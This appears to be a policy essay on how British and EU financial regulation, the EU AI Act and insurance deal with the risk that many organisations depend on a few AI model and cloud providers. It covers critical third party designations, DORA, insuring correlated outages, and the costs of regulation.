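Britain's Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the services the company sells to financial firms. They can set and enforce rules, demand information and investigate, according to HM Treasury (2024).

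A designated company must test its resilience, assess itself regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. It must also keep its customers informed when something goes wrong. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that banks and other customers remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

If the United States had supervised Change in this way, officials could have asked for proof that every remote login required a second form of authentication, and watched Change try to rebuild its systems on clean machines. They might still have missed an old portal, but a failed recovery test would have been much harder to overlook.

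The Treasury's first designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

Google is a model provider, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, but the Treasury designated both as cloud companies. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, which announced the first four designations, does not mention AI models. Oversight of a cloud company could make a model more reliable by protecting the data centres that run it, but it would not help if the provider withdrew the model.

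In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for more, recommending that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. HSF Kramer reports that after the July announcement the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said only that "there may come a time" to consider specific AI firms. The Treasury has said it wants to designate only a small number of companies.

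A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of UK financial firms' "high-materiality" systems, those that matter most to a firm (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). This figure does not show how many firms share one model provider or how quickly they could replace it, and the Treasury would need to know both before designating a provider. The reports firms must file from March 2027 may provide better evidence.

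However, waiting limits what regulators can do after an outage. When Claude, ChatGPT and Grok failed on 3 September, seven weeks after the first designations, British regulators could not use the new powers to demand a full explanation from Anthropic or OpenAI.

The EU has a similar law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Three EU regulators can designate a technology supplier as critical to finance and supervise it directly, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). They designated 19 suppliers in November 2025. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names eight of them, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. British and EU regulators agreed in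 January 2026 to cooperate on this work, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

DORA also places duties on the customer. Shelby points out that any AI system behind a financial service counts as technology under DORA, so a bank must test it, report incidents and manage the risk from its supplier. A European bank therefore has to plan for losing its model provider even if no regulator supervises the provider. British firms must likewise decide how much disruption to each important service they can tolerate, and stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios.

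Britain may also extend its powers beyond finance. According to the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), in October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

### Does the EU AI Act cover loss of service?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", but these duties probably do not cover an ordinary outage. Hacker and colleagues explain that, under the Act, a systemic risk must come from a model's high-impact capabilities, affect the wider market, and be able to spread along the chain of companies that build on the model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

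A long outage at a large model provider could meet the second and third parts of this definition. It fits the first part poorly because the harm depends on how many organisations rely on the model rather than on its capabilities. If 5,000 clinics used a modest model below the threshold, its failure would disrupt more organisations than the failure of a much more powerful model with few users.

A lawyer could reply that the dependence does come from the models' capabilities, because deployers rely on frontier models for being so capable. That reading is possible, but it would make almost any problem with a popular frontier model a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues consider the Act's definition too narrow and would include widespread disruption from the failure of one widely used model.

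Shelby distinguishes the AI Act, which is mainly about whether a system is safe, fair and well documented, from DORA, which is about whether a service continues when something fails. A model could comply with the AI Act and still leave its deployers with no fallback. DORA closes much of that gap for banks and insurers, but it does not apply to hospitals.

### Insuring losses that strike everyone at once

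Insurance works best when few customers claim in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 clinics, each with a 2% chance per year of an AI outage that costs it $50,000. The insurer would pay an average of $10 million a year, or $1,000 per clinic. If the outages are unrelated, its annual payout will almost always be between about $8 million and $12 million.

If all the clinics share a model provider, the average annual payout is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $500 million about once every 50 years. It has to keep nearly all of that money available. If investors want 8% a year for putting it at risk, that adds about $3,900 to each clinic's annual premium, for a total of nearly $5,000. The insurer could limit its total payout to $100 million instead, but each clinic would then recover only a fifth of its loss.

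This explains why insurers prefer to exclude such losses. But Trout and colleagues warn that most insurance for AI agents is "silent", meaning that an existing cyber or liability policy may cover the loss because it neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI. The insurer has not charged for the risk, and the customer can't be sure of being paid. They suggest that regulators push insurers to end silent cover by a fixed date, so that a hospital would at least know whether it is covered.

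They also want insurers to track how much of their business depends on each model provider and to include the risk of shared failures in their prices. For the most extreme AI disasters, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure, they propose special arrangements, including a fund owned jointly by AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a disaster happens, and government backstops.

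The report's precedent for a backstop is the terrorism insurance market after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the loss of cover held up construction and grounded aircraft. The comparison supports planning a backstop before a disaster, but several of the report's contributors work for insurers that could profit from such a scheme. A backstop could also give deployers less reason to prepare, unless it paid only those that had tested a fallback.

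### Could regulation make things worse?

Designation might help the largest companies grow even larger. Banks could treat it as a seal of approval, although the Treasury has said that it implies no judgement about quality. The first designations are only five months old, too recent to show any effect on competition, and Change became dominant without one. British regulators are also consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of supervision, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). A flat fee of £1 million would mean little to Amazon but a great deal to a smaller supplier, so a fee that rises with revenue would be fairer.

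Duplicated systems are also expensive. If 10,000 practices each spent the estimated $5,000 a year on a second clearinghouse, the total would be $50 million a year. That is a good argument against requiring a full backup for everything, but a weaker one against recovery standards for the supplier, because one standby system at the clearinghouse could protect all its customers. The clearinghouse has too little reason to pay for that system voluntarily, since its customers bear much of the loss. The same problem arises with model providers, whose contracts limit what they owe deployers after an outage. Some companies do manage to duplicate their systems. Wraight reports that Form3, a payments company, runs its services on several clouds at once.

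The hardest objection to answer is that governments can cause the disruption themselves, as the US did with its export-control order of June 2026. Better backups at Anthropic would have made no difference, and a British regulator could not have overruled the order. Governments could reduce this danger by limiting their own powers. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to stop using Claude, while Anthropic's customers had almost no warning that they would lose Fable 5. A law could require a transition period for existing customers except in an emergency. It could also require officials to check who depends on a model before they order its withdrawal, for which they would need a map of those dependencies.
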